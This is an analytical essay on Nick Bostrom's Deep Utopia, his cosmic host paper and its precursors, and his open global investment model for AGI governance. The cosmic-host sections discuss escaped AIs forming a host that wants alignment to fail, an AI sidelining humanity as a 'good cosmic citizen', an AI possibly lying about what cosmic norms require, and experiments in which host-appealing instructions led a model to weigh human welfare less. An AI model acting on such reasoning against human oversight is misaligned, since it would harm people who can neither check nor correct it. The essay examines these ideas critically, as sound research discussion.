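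Whether an invented goal counts as a purpose depends on what a person wants from a purpose. An invented goal can structure their days and challenge their abilities. People still play chess, for example, though computers have been better at it than any human for a generation. But someone who wants a reason that would hold whether or not they had chosen it can't get one from a goal they set themselves, because they can cancel that goal whenever they like.

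Plastic technology, which can change people's desires and feelings, makes this worse. A climber who is cold and frightened halfway up could remove his wish to reach the summit. His friend at the bottom could also remove her misery, and then nobody would need the climb. The arrangement lasts only while both of them refuse the shortcut, just as the rules of golf last only while the players agree to follow them.

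Purpose is more secure when it comes from ties that nobody set up to create it. Alexander mentions a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. She is dead, so nobody can edit her wish, and robots can't remember her on her family's behalf. Philosophers disagree about whether the wishes of the dead give anyone a reason to act, and a few such duties aren't enough to fill a life. Still, Alexander observes that most people today aren't transforming society either and get by on fairly modest purposes.

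He also has doubts about specific activities, including weightlifting and religion. If scientists could predict from weightlifters' genes and training exactly what they would lift next year, a contest would hold little suspense, and if competitors had artificial bodies, the richest would buy the win. Superintelligence might settle which religion, if any, is true, and worship without faith or mystery could come to feel like a routine chore.

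Utopians could answer by restricting knowledge as well as means, for example by competing in randomly assigned biological bodies and banning forecasts. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where utopian technology doesn't operate and a fall can kill you. Alexander likes this idea more than anything else in the book and regrets that Bostrom didn't develop it. Such zones raise the hard question of whether rescuers should save a dying climber who has changed his mind.

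Bayesian Investor objects that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. A reader from one of these cultures might need much less of Bostrom's defence.

### Boredom, interestingness and fulfilment

The obvious fear about utopia is that it would be dull. People in a plastic world could switch off the feeling of boredom. It is harder to say whether their lives would still be objectively boring, in which case a person who felt fascinated by the same afternoon for ten thousand years would be making a mistake. Bostrom discusses this under the heading of interestingness.

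Bostrom replies in part that an interesting story is different from a good life, since readers enjoy a novel about a shipwreck without wishing to be on board. He also points out that interestingness depends on scale. One person's life adds almost nothing new to a universe full of minds, but that is already nearly true among eight billion people, and few despair over it. A great deal can still be new within a family or a single life.

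Bostrom also doubts that novelty matters as much as the fear assumes. If it did, life would be best in infancy, when even a toy xylophone is new, and get worse from there. He offers other explanations for adults' nostalgia about childhood, such as the bills, responsibilities and ageing parents that came later. And some pleasures don't fade with repetition. You might have nothing left to learn from Shakespeare after decades of study, but a cup of tea on your 200th birthday could be as good as the one you had a century before.

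Bostrom is unsure whether a reader with a billion years would exhaust all possible art. If she did, she could shift her standards a little and attend to ever finer distinctions. This answer may concede too much. If she can change what counts as interesting whenever the supply runs low, she will never run out, but her standard no longer excludes anything, and it is hard to see how changing it differs from switching off her boredom. Bostrom's image of a kaleidoscope, which turns a fixed set of pieces into endlessly new patterns, is a better answer because it needs no change of standards. With it, he concedes that there would be sameness at one level and claims only that there would be variety at others.

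Fulfilment raises a similar difficulty. If it means developing one's abilities, someone who has developed them all seems to have nothing left to do. According to Cuthbertson, Bostrom recommends looking for the best trajectory instead of the best state. A life that grows slowly for a very long time may then be better than one that reaches its peak at once. Bostrom told Bi that ignorance might become scarce, and that people might save some mysteries for later, like bottles of a rare champagne. An AI could reveal the answers at any moment, so this kind of growth also depends on people agreeing not to use it that way.

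### Meaning and the work of Thaddeus Metz

A life can be pleasant, active and interesting and still seem pointless to the person living it. Bostrom turns to Thaddeus Metz, a leading philosopher of meaning in life, to address this worry. As Hammerton explains, Metz's theory holds that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. A doctor who spends thirty years developing a malaria vaccine meets both conditions, because she cares about something good and helps bring it about. In deep utopia she could care just as much, but the vaccine would exist without her, so on Metz's account her life would lack one of the main ingredients of meaning.

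Bostrom grants this but questions whether the second condition is necessary. A virtuous person can love and appreciate the good things around her. Utopia would contain more of them, so she would have better opportunities to do this than anyone has now, and Bostrom asks why that wouldn't be enough.

A natural objection is that we think more highly of a nurse on a ward than of someone who sits at home admiring nurses. But the admirer is leaving patients to somebody else. If nobody were ill, he would neglect no one, and it's much less obvious that anything would be wrong with his life. The example therefore doesn't show that producing value always matters, and may only show that ignoring people who need you is bad. Someone who thinks achievement matters for its own sake will still regard utopia as a loss.

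Bostrom then proposes his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". The purpose must be big enough to organize much of a person's life (encompassing), and the reason for it must come from beyond their everyday concerns (transcendental). A round of golf would meet neither condition, but a religious vocation could meet both. On Hammerton's reading, so could a life of virtuously loving the good, because the theory doesn't require anyone to produce the good.

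Hammerton considers the theory a reasonable contender, though not a groundbreaking one. He objects that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals, and so shows at most that one plausible theory allows meaningful lives in utopia. He also objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh one kind of value against another. If utopia multiplied a person's pleasure by ten but halved the meaning in her life, for example, readers couldn't use the book to work out whether she had gained overall.

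Hammerton supplies the likely reply, that technical value theory was never the aim, and it fits with what Bostrom says in interviews. That is a fair excuse for leaving the gap, but the gap matters. His optimism relies on the idea that rich experience can compensate for missing purpose, and without some method of comparison this remains a hunch. (Metz, for his part, called the book "brilliant" in an endorsement on Bostrom's page, which needn't mean that he accepts its criticism of his theory.)

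### Who would live there, and how they would get there

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the scenario deserves so much attention. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, published on Overcoming Bias, he writes that creatures like us are unlikely to stay rich, peaceful and in control of such a world for long, and that whoever lives in it won't share the values of a present-day Western academic. He complains that Bostrom says little about honour, conquest, or having descendants as numerous as the stars.

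Bostrom answers the charge of improbability by describing deep utopia as a "philosophical particle accelerator", which creates extreme conditions to separate values that ordinary life mixes together. A thought experiment can do this even if it never comes true. For example, nobody has to ask how much of the worth of parenthood lies in being useful to the child until they imagine a better carer. But the method can only test the values put into it, so Hanson's complaint about the narrow selection still applies.

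Davis objects that Bostrom never explores how nonhumans would fare, although a plastic world would be home mostly to nonhuman minds. The lectures are mainly about people like their audience, but "never" is too strong, because one of the book's characters is a superintelligent space heater. Bostrom also says in interviews that he wants the future to go well for animals and digital minds.

Bostrom deliberately leaves out how to reach utopia. He told Clearer Thinking that the book "brackets" the technical problem of alignment, the political problem of governing AI and the ethical problem of how to treat digital minds. He thinks most of humanity's effort should go into those problems, but that someone should at some point ask what comes afterwards. He hopes that a government, an AI company or a worldwide assembly will one day have to decide what future it wants, and that its members will first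 read the book and approach the question in a generous and playful spirit.

This is a reasonable division of labour for a book about value, and it isn't an evasion, since Bostrom announces it. But the route to utopia may settle part of what he leaves open. In a post-work world people live on what they own or on what others give them, so whoever controls the machines could decide which leisure cultures and traditions survive, and whether anyone may enter a zone without rescue. Bostrom also says early on that he is discussing utopia now because civilization is nearing a critical juncture. Hammerton notes that Bostrom never returns to this or says which present choices his conclusions should affect. Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence does connect utopia to a present choice, by counting longer and better lives as reasons to launch sooner.

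## The cosmic host paper (2024): whether AI should follow norms set by powers beyond humanity

*Deep Utopia* assumes that people build a superintelligence that serves them well. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) asks whether a superintelligence should serve only people. He thinks that beings far more powerful than humans, which he calls the cosmic host, probably exist. They could be distant civilizations, a god, or whoever is running a simulation that we live in. He thinks these beings may have norms of their own, and that people may have good reason to build AI that respects those norms.

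### The argument step by step

Bostrom wrote the paper as sixteen pages of nested bullet points and labels it a draft. Without the side issues, the argument is:

1. A cosmic host probably exists, meaning one or more entities "whose preferences and concordats dominate at the largest scale".
2. The host may care about what happens here, and may be able to influence it even without physical access to our region.
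3. The host's preferences or agreements may amount to norms for the whole cosmos, as the Geneva Conventions are norms for countries.
4. If such norms exist, people have prudential reasons to respect them, moral reasons, or both.
5. People therefore have reason to design any superintelligence they build so that it respects the norms too.
6. The host may want a superintelligence to exist here, provided that it is cooperative, and so may object to delays that make it likelier that nobody ever builds one.

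Bostrom says "probably" only about the host's existence, and mostly describes the later steps of his argument as things that may be true. If each of the first four steps had a 70 percent chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all four were right would be about 24 percent. That would still be worth taking seriously, just as a company would take seriously a one-in-four chance that a regulator was watching it.

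He also says the paper leaves out other things that matter to what humanity should do. In his 2026 paper on timing, he sets aside factors like the cosmic host as "arcane" and considers only "mundane" ones.

### Who might belong to the host

Distant civilizations are the easiest members to picture. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many very advanced civilizations. Astronomers don't know whether it is infinite, but a flat universe that doesn't loop back on itself would be. Even a finite universe could be far larger than the part we can observe. Bostrom says it is arguably unlikely that the observable part contains another civilization, which fits the Institute's work on the Fermi paradox. The civilizations he has in mind may therefore be too far away to send us a signal. Some theories of physics include other universes, and no signal could reach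 us from those either.

A powerful god would also meet the definition, and a single god would make a perfectly unified host. Bostrom mentions that some religious views support this possibility but doesn't argue for it. Lincoln Cannon, a religious transhumanist, is less cautious in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024). He holds that anyone who trusts in a superhuman future for humanity can't coherently doubt that superhuman intelligence already exists, and he takes Bostrom's paper as a sign that secular thinkers can't remain atheists for much longer. According to Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host*, Cannon presented this reply at a colloquium that discussed AI and the world's religions.

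Cannon draws this inference too quickly, because humanity could be among the first to develop superhuman intelligence, or such intelligence could be possible but rare. Bostrom's definition also doesn't require a host to have created the universe, be good, or deserve worship, so a group of old and very capable machines would satisfy it.

Bostrom also counts superintelligences that people will create as part of the cosmic host. This makes the argument slightly circular, because people would be designing a being whose norms they were supposed to follow.

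Showing that a cosmic host exists is harder than showing that advanced beings exist. An infinite universe could contain countless civilizations that each govern their own neighbourhood and agree on nothing. No one's preferences would then dominate at the scale of the cosmos, so the argument's first step would fail even though advanced beings existed.

### The simulation argument

Simulators would be beings who run computer models so detailed that the people in them are conscious. Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: civilizations like ours almost always die out before they can run such models, those that could run them almost never simulate many histories like their own, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

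Suppose that 1,000 civilizations reach our level and ten of them survive to technological maturity. One of those ten runs a million simulated histories, each with as many people in it as a real one. There are then a million simulated histories and 1,000 real ones, so about 99.9 percent of the people with experiences like ours live in simulations. If f is the fraction of civilizations that run simulations and N is the average number of histories that each of those runs, then

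simulated share = fN / (fN + 1).

In the example, f is 0.001 and N is 1,000,000, which gives a share of 1,000/1,001. Bostrom thinks that if you can't tell from your experience which kind of history you are in, your confidence that you are simulated should match that share. With a million simulations per interested civilization, it would fall below one half only if fewer than one civilization in a million ever ran them.

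The argument doesn't show which of the three possibilities is true. Bostrom once put the chance that we are simulated at 20 to 30 percent, according to *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a long critique posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, but he now declines to give a figure. The argument assumes that a computer can produce consciousness. The philosopher Brian Weatherson disputed the step from the share of people who are simulated to how confident you should be that you are one of them, and Bostrom replied in 2005.

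The cosmic host paper also discusses how quantum physics could affect your chance of being simulated. Suppose that a quantum coin flip decides whether a simulator ever arises, and that this simulator would run 999 histories. If only one outcome happens, your chance of being simulated is about 50 percent. (This assumes that your own existence isn't evidence for a more populous world, which some philosophers think it is.) On the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes happen in separate branches, so the simulations certainly exist. If each branch has half the weight, the simulated histories have a total weight of 499.5 and the two real ones a total of 1, so your chance of being simulated rises to 99.8 percent. But Bostrom thinks this may change nothing for someone who values all branches impartially, because the expected amount of simulated life is the same either way.

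### Cooperation without contact

Two civilizations that can never exchange a signal can't trade with or threaten each other in the ordinary way. Some philosophers think such civilizations can still have reason to help each other, provided each cares about what happens in the other's region.

Suppose one civilization values music wherever it exists, including music it will never hear, and the other values forests in the same way. Each can give up 1 unit of what it values at home to create 3 units of what the other values. Because the two civilizations think so alike, the music lovers estimate a 90 percent chance that the forest lovers will help if the music lovers do, and a 10 percent chance if they don't. For the music lovers, helping is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 units on average, and refusing is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. If the two civilizations are only slightly alike, the chances might be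 50 and 40 percent. Refusing is then worth 1.2 units and helping only 0.5.

The music lovers' choice is evidence of what similar minds choose, just as one identical twin's blood type is evidence of the other's, but it doesn't cause anyone to plant a forest or compose a song. The LessWrong critique uses the standard name for this, "evidential cooperation in large worlds", and distinguishes it from acausal trade. In acausal trade, each side works out what the other would offer and keeps its own half of the deal because it predicts that the other will keep its half only if it does so.

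### Why the host's wishes might bind anyone

Powerful beings might care about places they don't control, perhaps because they are benevolent. One member of the host might also want us to act in a certain way because another member will respond to what we do. Even a host with full control might choose not to impose its preferences. Bostrom imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm and could legally inject a serum that guaranteed it. They might choose not to use it out of respect for the child's autonomy and still care a great deal about what the child decides.

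A host that couldn't reach us could still influence us by predicting our behaviour and basing its treatment of things we care about elsewhere on that prediction. It might also deal with us later, if we met its members or created a new one.

Wishes become norms only if some agreement supports them, and Bostrom suggests several ways it could arise. Civilizations with AI advisers and the power to redesign themselves might converge on the same values. Members of the cosmic host could develop rules through contact, as countries do, or coordinate without ever meeting by predicting one another. He also allows that AIs that don't follow their makers' intentions might mostly deviate in the same direction, and so agree among themselves.

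The prudential reason to respect such norms is that breaking them could have bad consequences for us. Bostrom offers three moral reasons, which suit different theories of ethics:

- Cosmic norms, or idealized versions of them, might be part of what morality is.
- We might owe the host the ordinary respect that people owe to others' wishes. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, you have some reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it.
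- If moral truths are independent of what anyone wants, the host is more likely than we are to have found them, because it surpasses us in nearly every other kind of knowledge.

The train example shows that consideration for others doesn't depend on fear of them. But in that example, the passengers have told you what they want. If you only had a theory that there might be passengers in another carriage, and didn't know whether they wanted the windows open or closed, you would have much less reason to do anything.

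### AI as a good cosmic citizen

Bostrom thinks people have reasons to make any superintelligence a good cosmic citizen, similar to those parents usually have for wanting their children to become good citizens, for the children's sake and for everyone else's. The superintelligence would respect the host's norms, cooperate broadly, and help settle conflicts among the host's members if it could do so without clumsy meddling. The norms might let it use some of its resources for its own purposes or those of its makers. But it shouldn't insist on whatever share of influence humans find fair. Bostrom says it isn't for us to choose between rules such as one vote per person, per civilization or per unit of energy.

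Bostrom suspects that it might be wrong to calculate how to get the most out of the cosmic host, and adds that "game theory may be morally suspect". This fits awkwardly with the rest of the paper, where he uses game-theoretic reasoning to explain how the host could coordinate.

He then considers what the host would want. People know little about cosmic norms and can't affect much beyond one planet. A superintelligence could work out the norms better and act on them across a far larger region. A fully deferential one would shut itself down if it came to believe the host would rather it didn't exist, so there is a limit to how badly its creation could turn out for the host, but a quarrelsome one could be worse for the host than no superintelligence at all.

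Bostrom thinks a delay of a few decades would in itself matter little to the host. It could matter somewhat if the host cares about particular people, because around 60 million die each year. The bigger concern is that a delay could become permanent. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead over its rivals voluntarily pauses to check its safety mechanisms. In the other, governments ban anyone in the world from running an advanced AI model. The developer's pause ends naturally when competitors catch up, but the ban creates agencies and attitudes that may outlast the six months. He infers that the host would mind the ban more.

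Bostrom is much less sure whether an earlier superintelligence would have a better or worse character from the host's point of view. More time might let researchers solve alignment, but he doesn't know how much the host would value an AI aligned with humans. He also says the host may prefer to wait for a solution if waiting doesn't raise the risk of never building superintelligence, so the paper doesn't support a general rush. The host would also lose less from our failure if other civilizations were going to settle our region anyway, but he doesn't consider this possibility when discussing timing.

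### Two earlier drafts

The idea comes partly from a fallback plan for AI safety. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) considers what to do if superintelligence arrives before anyone knows how to program human values into it. Bostrom suggested giving the AI a simpler goal that would make it follow the lead of alien AIs, in the hope that some of them were friendly to creatures like us. In one version, the AI would work out what instructions the aliens would send if someone asked them.

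His new proposal relied on acausal trade. Programmers would give the AI the goal of having a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file, exist in every distant region of the universe. Our AI couldn't put the cookies there, but alien AIs could make them using almost no resources. In return, our AI would give the aliens some influence over what it did here, and any aliens that cared about us could use that influence to help us.

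Leaving out a tiny extra term, the AI would maximize

U = U₁(1 + γU₂).

U₁ is the AI's main goal, which may have ended up as something unintended, such as the number of paperclips. U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make a cookie, and γ sets how much that matters. Suppose the AI controls 100 billion galaxies, γ is 0.1, and no alien would make cookies without a trade. Persuading 1 percent of them to do so multiplies U by 1.001, so the AI should be willing to give up about 100 million galaxies for it. (Bostrom says a billion, which seems to be a slip, since his formula gives a tenth of that.) He then assumes the aliens capture only 1 percent of this gain, only 1 percent of them have any human-friendly values, and those values have 1 percent of the influence among them. With the corrected figure, humans would still get 100 galaxies.

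Most of the draft is about what could go wrong. If the AI counted every alien AI equally, the aliens could gain influence by copying themselves, so it should count only those that arose independently. If many young civilizations built cookie-loving AIs, ours might find that others had already traded for the cookies it wanted. Bostrom also explains why the human genome would make a bad cookie. No alien could guess it in a small universe. But if the universe were big enough to contain other species with our DNA, almost every possible genome would have some AI that wanted it, so aliens could build one at random and still find an AI to trade with.

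Bostrom set out the moral theory later, in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), which he wrote while at the Institute. He treats morality as the rules that a community would enforce if its members were slightly better informed and more consistent. Communities are nested, as a professional association is within a country and a country within humanity, and each can have its own norms. He introduced the cosmic host as whatever might be at the top of this hierarchy. A worker who deals directly only with a junior manager still benefits from knowing what the senior manager wants, because that affects how the junior manager will react.

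In the same draft, Bostrom suggested building AI that complies with "celestial morality". He expected humans to have a modest say in the norms. Humans might earn some influence through their own strength, or get a little from something like a cosmic welfare system.

In 2014 Bostrom mainly wanted to get help for humans, although he also mentioned that sharing influence with others might be nice. By 2022 he had the ideas of the cosmic host and nested norms. The 2024 paper repeats his definition of the host almost word for word and adds a case for its existence, a distinction between control and influence, separate prudential and moral reasons for following its norms, and a discussion of when it would want superintelligence.

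### Whether anyone could know the norms

Bostrom anticipates this objection and grants that people who have heard nothing from the host may have only their own moral thinking to go on. They could still ask how a question would look to a disinterested observer, or to a species with a different evolutionary history. They could also save resources until they know more, and a superintelligence could take over the search for the host's norms.

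In the 2022 draft, Bostrom guessed that people should avoid harming things the host is likely to care about, promote cooperation, contribute resources, and be modest. He also guessed that the whole code might reduce to something like loving kindness. This is good advice, but a decent person would recommend most of it without having heard of the host. The host makes a practical difference only when its norms depart from ordinary morality, and the guesses have the least support in those cases. One such guess, which he marked with a question mark, is that we should prevent existential risk and build AI so that resources come under the control of cosmic norms.

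The critic on LessWrong similarly complains that humility is sensible but gives little guidance to anyone who doesn't know the norms. *What can we say about the cosmic host* also offers a minimal list of norms, which includes keeping one's beliefs accurate, giving some weight to every being that can be harmed, putting the prevention of extreme suffering first, and avoiding irreversible steps. The critic derives this list by assuming that at least some alien minds are reflective and cooperative, but also gives reasons to doubt that minds elsewhere are much like ours. For example, the astronomer Charles Lineweaver notes that octopuses have dexterous limbs but nothing like human technology.

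A superintelligence might not settle the matter either. It could reason well about what cooperative aliens would agree on, but the critic points out that it might need evidence from telescopes to learn whether any exist. Bostrom may be right that it would do better than we could, but it could still know very little.

### Rival hosts

If one powerful civilization rewards newcomers for spreading through space, and another, equally powerful and equally likely to exist, punishes them for it, the two possibilities cancel out and give people no new reason to expand or hold back. Pascal's wager holds that believing in God is prudent because the possible reward is infinite, and critics have long raised the same objection to it, that a different god might punish that belief.

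Bostrom anticipates that the host's members may disagree, but he doesn't discuss this kind of cancellation directly. He comes closest when he argues that rivals can favour a common norm, as two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop the fighting. This works for very general norms, since almost any host would rather have a cooperative neighbour than a quarrelsome one, whatever else it wanted. But the argument doesn't help with specific questions, such as whether to settle other planets or how many digital minds to create.

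Many advanced civilizations may also want nothing from us. The critic lists several kinds, including civilizations that stay at home because expansion isn't worth the effort, and others that keep silent for fear of attack. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković hypothesize that some sleep for billions of years until a colder universe makes computation more efficient. If most capable civilizations are like this, those with cosmic ambitions may be a small minority, and it is less clear why their agreements should bind everyone else.

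A host that is too united raises another problem. The critic defines a norm as a standard that several parties expect one another to keep, and says that a rule one party can impose with almost no effort is domination rather than a norm. A simulator who could delete our world at will could impose rules in this way. We might be wise to obey, as a hostage would be, but any moral reason to obey would have to come from something other than the simulator's power.

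### Whether distant beings give us reasons

Philosophers who hold causal decision theory judge an act only by its effects. They would tell the music lovers not to help, because helping would leave the music lovers 1 unit worse off without changing what the forest lovers choose. Opponents reply that civilizations that reason this way can expect to find themselves in worlds where nobody helps. The dispute is unresolved, and Bostrom doesn't take it up in the paper, saying only that an AI's decision theory may affect how cooperative it is.

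Those who accept evidential reasoning still need to know how strong the correlation is. The correlation between humans and an alien machine might be very weak, and in the example a weak correlation wasn't enough. A defender could answer that an infinite universe also contains civilizations almost identical to ours, and that weak correlations with many others might add up, but nobody knows how to estimate either effect.

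The argument doesn't depend entirely on this dispute. Even someone who rejects non-causal reasons can take seriously the possibility that simulators, a god, or aliens we later meet could affect us directly. But the best evidence that a host exists is the likely size of the universe, which mainly supports the existence of civilizations that can never reach us. The evidence for the first step therefore gives little support to the prudential reason in the fourth, which depends on members of the host that could reward or punish us. This problem affects the moral reasons less, since we can owe consideration to someone who will never know about it.

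In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* Bostrom wrote that cosmic cooperation is worth some investment if it has "even a small chance of 'working'". That seems fair when the investment is small, such as being kinder to animals or more modest in our plans for space. The argument becomes less convincing as the investment grows, because reasoning from small chances and enormous stakes could justify almost any sacrifice. Bostrom listed this kind of problem among his questions for future research.

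### Whether the argument could justify handing control to AI

Bostrom objects to an "exclusive focus" on the welfare of humans and other earthly beings, but his view still allows caring about them a great deal, and he doesn't tell people to hand over control. He also suspects that the host would often prefer aligned AI, because human values are easily satisfied. Most people would rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1 percent chance of a hundred, which makes humans easy to accommodate.

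Other parts of the paper point the opposite way. Bostrom notes that building an AI that suits the host could be technically easier than building one that fully follows human wishes. In an appendix, he considers a host made up mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control and happened to share a goal. Such a host might prefer that our alignment efforts fail too, so that the new AI would join its side. He presents this as one possibility among several and doesn't recommend acting on it. But on some of his assumptions, an AI that pushed humanity aside and cooperated with the host could count as a good cosmic citizen. He recognizes that the host's interests may differ from ours, but gives no rule for how much ours should count when they do.

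A related problem is that nobody could check the AI's work. If a superintelligence trained to follow cosmic norms announced that they required most of Earth's energy to go to its own computations, its makers couldn't tell whether it was right, mistaken or lying. Patients can look at a surgeon's record, but no AI would have a record on cosmic norms. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would understand the norms better than we do, but that doesn't settle whether people should let it act on them.

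Limiting the weight given to cosmic norms would reduce the danger. The critic suggests starting with a small weight and raising it as evidence grows that the norms exist and it becomes clearer what they require. Bostrom's 2014 formula included such a limit, γ, but the later paper has no equivalent.

The critic has also tested whether current language models give more weight to the host's presumed wishes when instructed to. Several models with different philosophical leanings negotiated changes to a constitution, a document setting out how an AI should behave. Another model merged their amendments into two versions, one putting the probability that the host exists at 10 percent and the other at 90 percent. Models then answered 30 moral dilemmas, adapted from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories, in which they could favour human welfare, less suffering or the host's presumed wishes.

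In early results with models from late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's side more often under the 90 percent version. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generally favoured reducing suffering, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured humans. The follow-up, *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, adds a constitution that uses similar reasoning about cooperation but doesn't mention the cosmos, simulations or human welfare. This should help separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the cosmic vocabulary.

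These experiments show that a few pages of instructions, appealing to a being that nobody has detected, can lead at least one capable model to give less weight to human welfare in fictional cases. They can't show what a superintelligence would discover about the host, and models both wrote the scenarios and answered them. In separate trials, pairs of models discussed the paper at length, and some raised an objection that Bostrom doesn't address: talk of a cosmic host can hide a political question about what people want from AI and who gets to decide.

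## Open global investment (2025): AGI built by companies with shareholders around the world

Bostrom's next working paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), is about who should decide what AI does. He proposes relying on familiar human institutions: companies would build AGI, people and governments all over the world would own shares in them, and the host country's government would set the safety rules. He calls this open global investment (OGI).

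Bostrom posted version 1.0 of the paper on 10 July 2025. Version 1.11, which adds an appendix on American law, followed on LessWrong on 27 August. In a preface to that version, he calls open global investment "basically the status quo", because companies with outside investors already lead AI development. He says he doesn't have very high conviction in the model, but wants people to be able to compare it with bolder plans, such as a government project or a new international organization.

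Although the model is close to the present system, it can still guide decisions. If it is roughly right, governments should encourage wider share ownership and promise to respect that ownership. Perhaps more importantly for Bostrom, they should avoid moving further from the model, for example by nationalizing the AI companies.

### Five elements and two versions

The model has five elements:

1. Investors in many countries can buy shares in the companies that build AGI.
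2. Companies and governments reduce the risk of expropriation, meaning that a state seizes a company or its investors' property.
3. The companies adopt stronger internal governance than usual, for example a board that meets more often and has its own resources for checking on management.
4. A government sets a framework for responsible AI development, or forms a partnership with the company.
5. Countries add international agreements, as far as these are desirable and feasible.

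In the version Bostrom calls OGI-1, a single company leads. Governments help it get ahead with subsidies and tax breaks, and may restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips. It can also buy those competitors, and the government agrees not to enforce competition law against it. In OGI-N, which is much closer to the present situation, several companies compete and none gets this treatment.

Bostrom doesn't choose between a single AGI company and several competing ones. If AGI is just another useful technology, competition should bring lower prices and faster progress. If it could kill everyone, one developer with a large lead may be better, because it can stop to test safeguards without losing the race. But a single company would have far more power over everyone else, so the choice depends partly on whether you fear a careless race or a monopoly more.

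### An imaginary AGI Corp

Bostrom's worked example is "AGI Corp", a single American company listed on the stock market. Private individuals, pension funds and foreign governments buy its shares. Even strategic rivals of the United States may invest, perhaps up to 20 percent per country.

AGI Corp has three classes of shares, all of which carry a right to profits. A class A share has 1 vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world might be able to buy class A shares, while classes B and C could be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. China, for instance, could then earn profits from class A shares without accepting the framework, but would have to accept it to get much influence. Founders and other key parties might receive class C shares.

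The numbers are only illustrative, but under them a very small stake could control the company. If one share in every thousand were class C and the rest were class A, the class C holders would own a thousandth of the company but could outvote everyone else by 1,000 votes to 999.

To protect investors, American leaders would regularly promise not to nationalize AGI Corp or impose confiscatory taxes on it, ideally in laws and treaties. The company could also keep some data centres and intellectual property abroad, so that seizing its American assets would not capture the whole business. Bostrom also suggests a technical safeguard in which, say, fifteen countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which keep running only while at least six messages arrive. Any ten countries could then shut down the data centres together if the United States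 broke its promises, but no country could do so alone.

### Who would set the safety rules

Bostrom's model covers both ownership and regulation, and he leaves regulation mostly to governments. The United States could ban a dangerous product, stop a company from working on more advanced models until it met safety standards, and vet technical staff to prevent espionage. Other countries would regulate how people used AI within their own borders.

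Bostrom uses American defence contractors as a precedent. Lockheed Martin is a private company with ordinary shareholders, but the government has great control over it as its main customer. Officials also decide who gets a security clearance, monitor production inside contractors' facilities, and can use the Defense Production Act to make a company put government orders first.

Ordinary regulation may be too slow if AI improves very quickly. Bostrom compares the situation to a military campaign, which commanders can't run by issuing regulations in advance. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or officials who work inside the company. At the extreme, the two could form a public-private partnership, a mild form of nationalization that he still considers compatible with the open global investment model.

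Bostrom says little about what the safety rules should require, and puts the details outside the scope of the paper. This is a large omission for anyone whose main worry is misaligned AI, because two companies with identical shareholders could behave very differently if only one of them had to pass strict tests before training a larger model.

### Why rely on shareholders

Bostrom gives three reasons for the model. Property rights and company law are old and well tested, so they may survive the strain of an AI boom better than an institution designed for the occasion. Wide ownership gives powerful people a reason to defend those rights. The model also has a realistic chance of adoption if AGI is only a few years away, because it needs no treaty and suits the companies and investors who already have power in the industry.

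He compares the second reason to what multinational companies do in countries with unreliable courts. Before building an expensive mine or pipeline, they may bring in prominent local families as co-investors, because the families would then lose money if the government seized the project. Similarly, a senator with a large holding in AGI Corp has a personal reason to oppose nationalization, and foreign leaders who own shares have less reason to sabotage the company.

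But the same senator has a reason to oppose a safety rule that would cost AGI Corp half its profits. The model depends on investors who protect the company from seizure and still accept costly regulation. Bostrom doesn't explain how to get both, although the companies' interest in public trust might help.

### The inequality comparison

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to dispute the idea that a government project would be fairer than one owned by shareholders. The coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything.

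To calculate it, line people up from poorest to richest and plot how much of the total each successive part of the line owns. If B is the area under that curve, then

G = 1 − 2B.

Bostrom imagines that the United States nationalizes AGI and gives every American an equal stake. Americans are 4.2 percent of humanity, so the Lorenz curve stays at zero for the first 95.8 percent of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under the curve is ½ × 0.042 = 0.021. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice that area, or about 0.96.

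For OGI, Bostrom uses the existing distribution of wealth. The Gini coefficient of global wealth was about 0.89 in 2022. He guesses that the figure for global stock ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, because shares are more concentrated than wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of public shares but only about 35 percent of all wealth. On these figures, OGI is slightly less unequal than the national project.

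The result depends heavily on that guess. If a fraction z of people own nothing, and g is the Gini coefficient among the rest, then for the whole population

G = z + (1 − z)g.

If four in five people worldwide own no shares, even through a pension, and inequality among the rest is 0.8, overall inequality is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, the same as for nationalization. Bostrom acknowledges that standard databases don't measure global stock ownership precisely, so his ranking could easily be wrong.

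He also assumes that people would own AGI Corp in the same proportions as they own the world's shares. A young technology company usually belongs mostly to its founders, staff and early backers, and listing it on a stock exchange doesn't take their shares away. A later buyer pays the market price, which already includes much of the profit that investors expect.

Votes are an even bigger problem for the comparison, because the Gini coefficient counts half the votes as half the influence, when they can give nearly all of it. If seven founders had 50.1 percent of the votes in AGI Corp and everyone else on Earth had an equal share of the rest, the Gini coefficient for votes would be only about 0.50, far lower than for nationalization. Yet the founders would win every vote decided by a simple majority, even if the other eight billion people all voted against them.

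Investment firms also vote on behalf of many small savers. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies. Bostrom compares this to a representative democracy, in which citizens elect politicians to make decisions for them. The comparison is weak, since few savers choose a fund for how it votes, and most probably don't know how theirs does.

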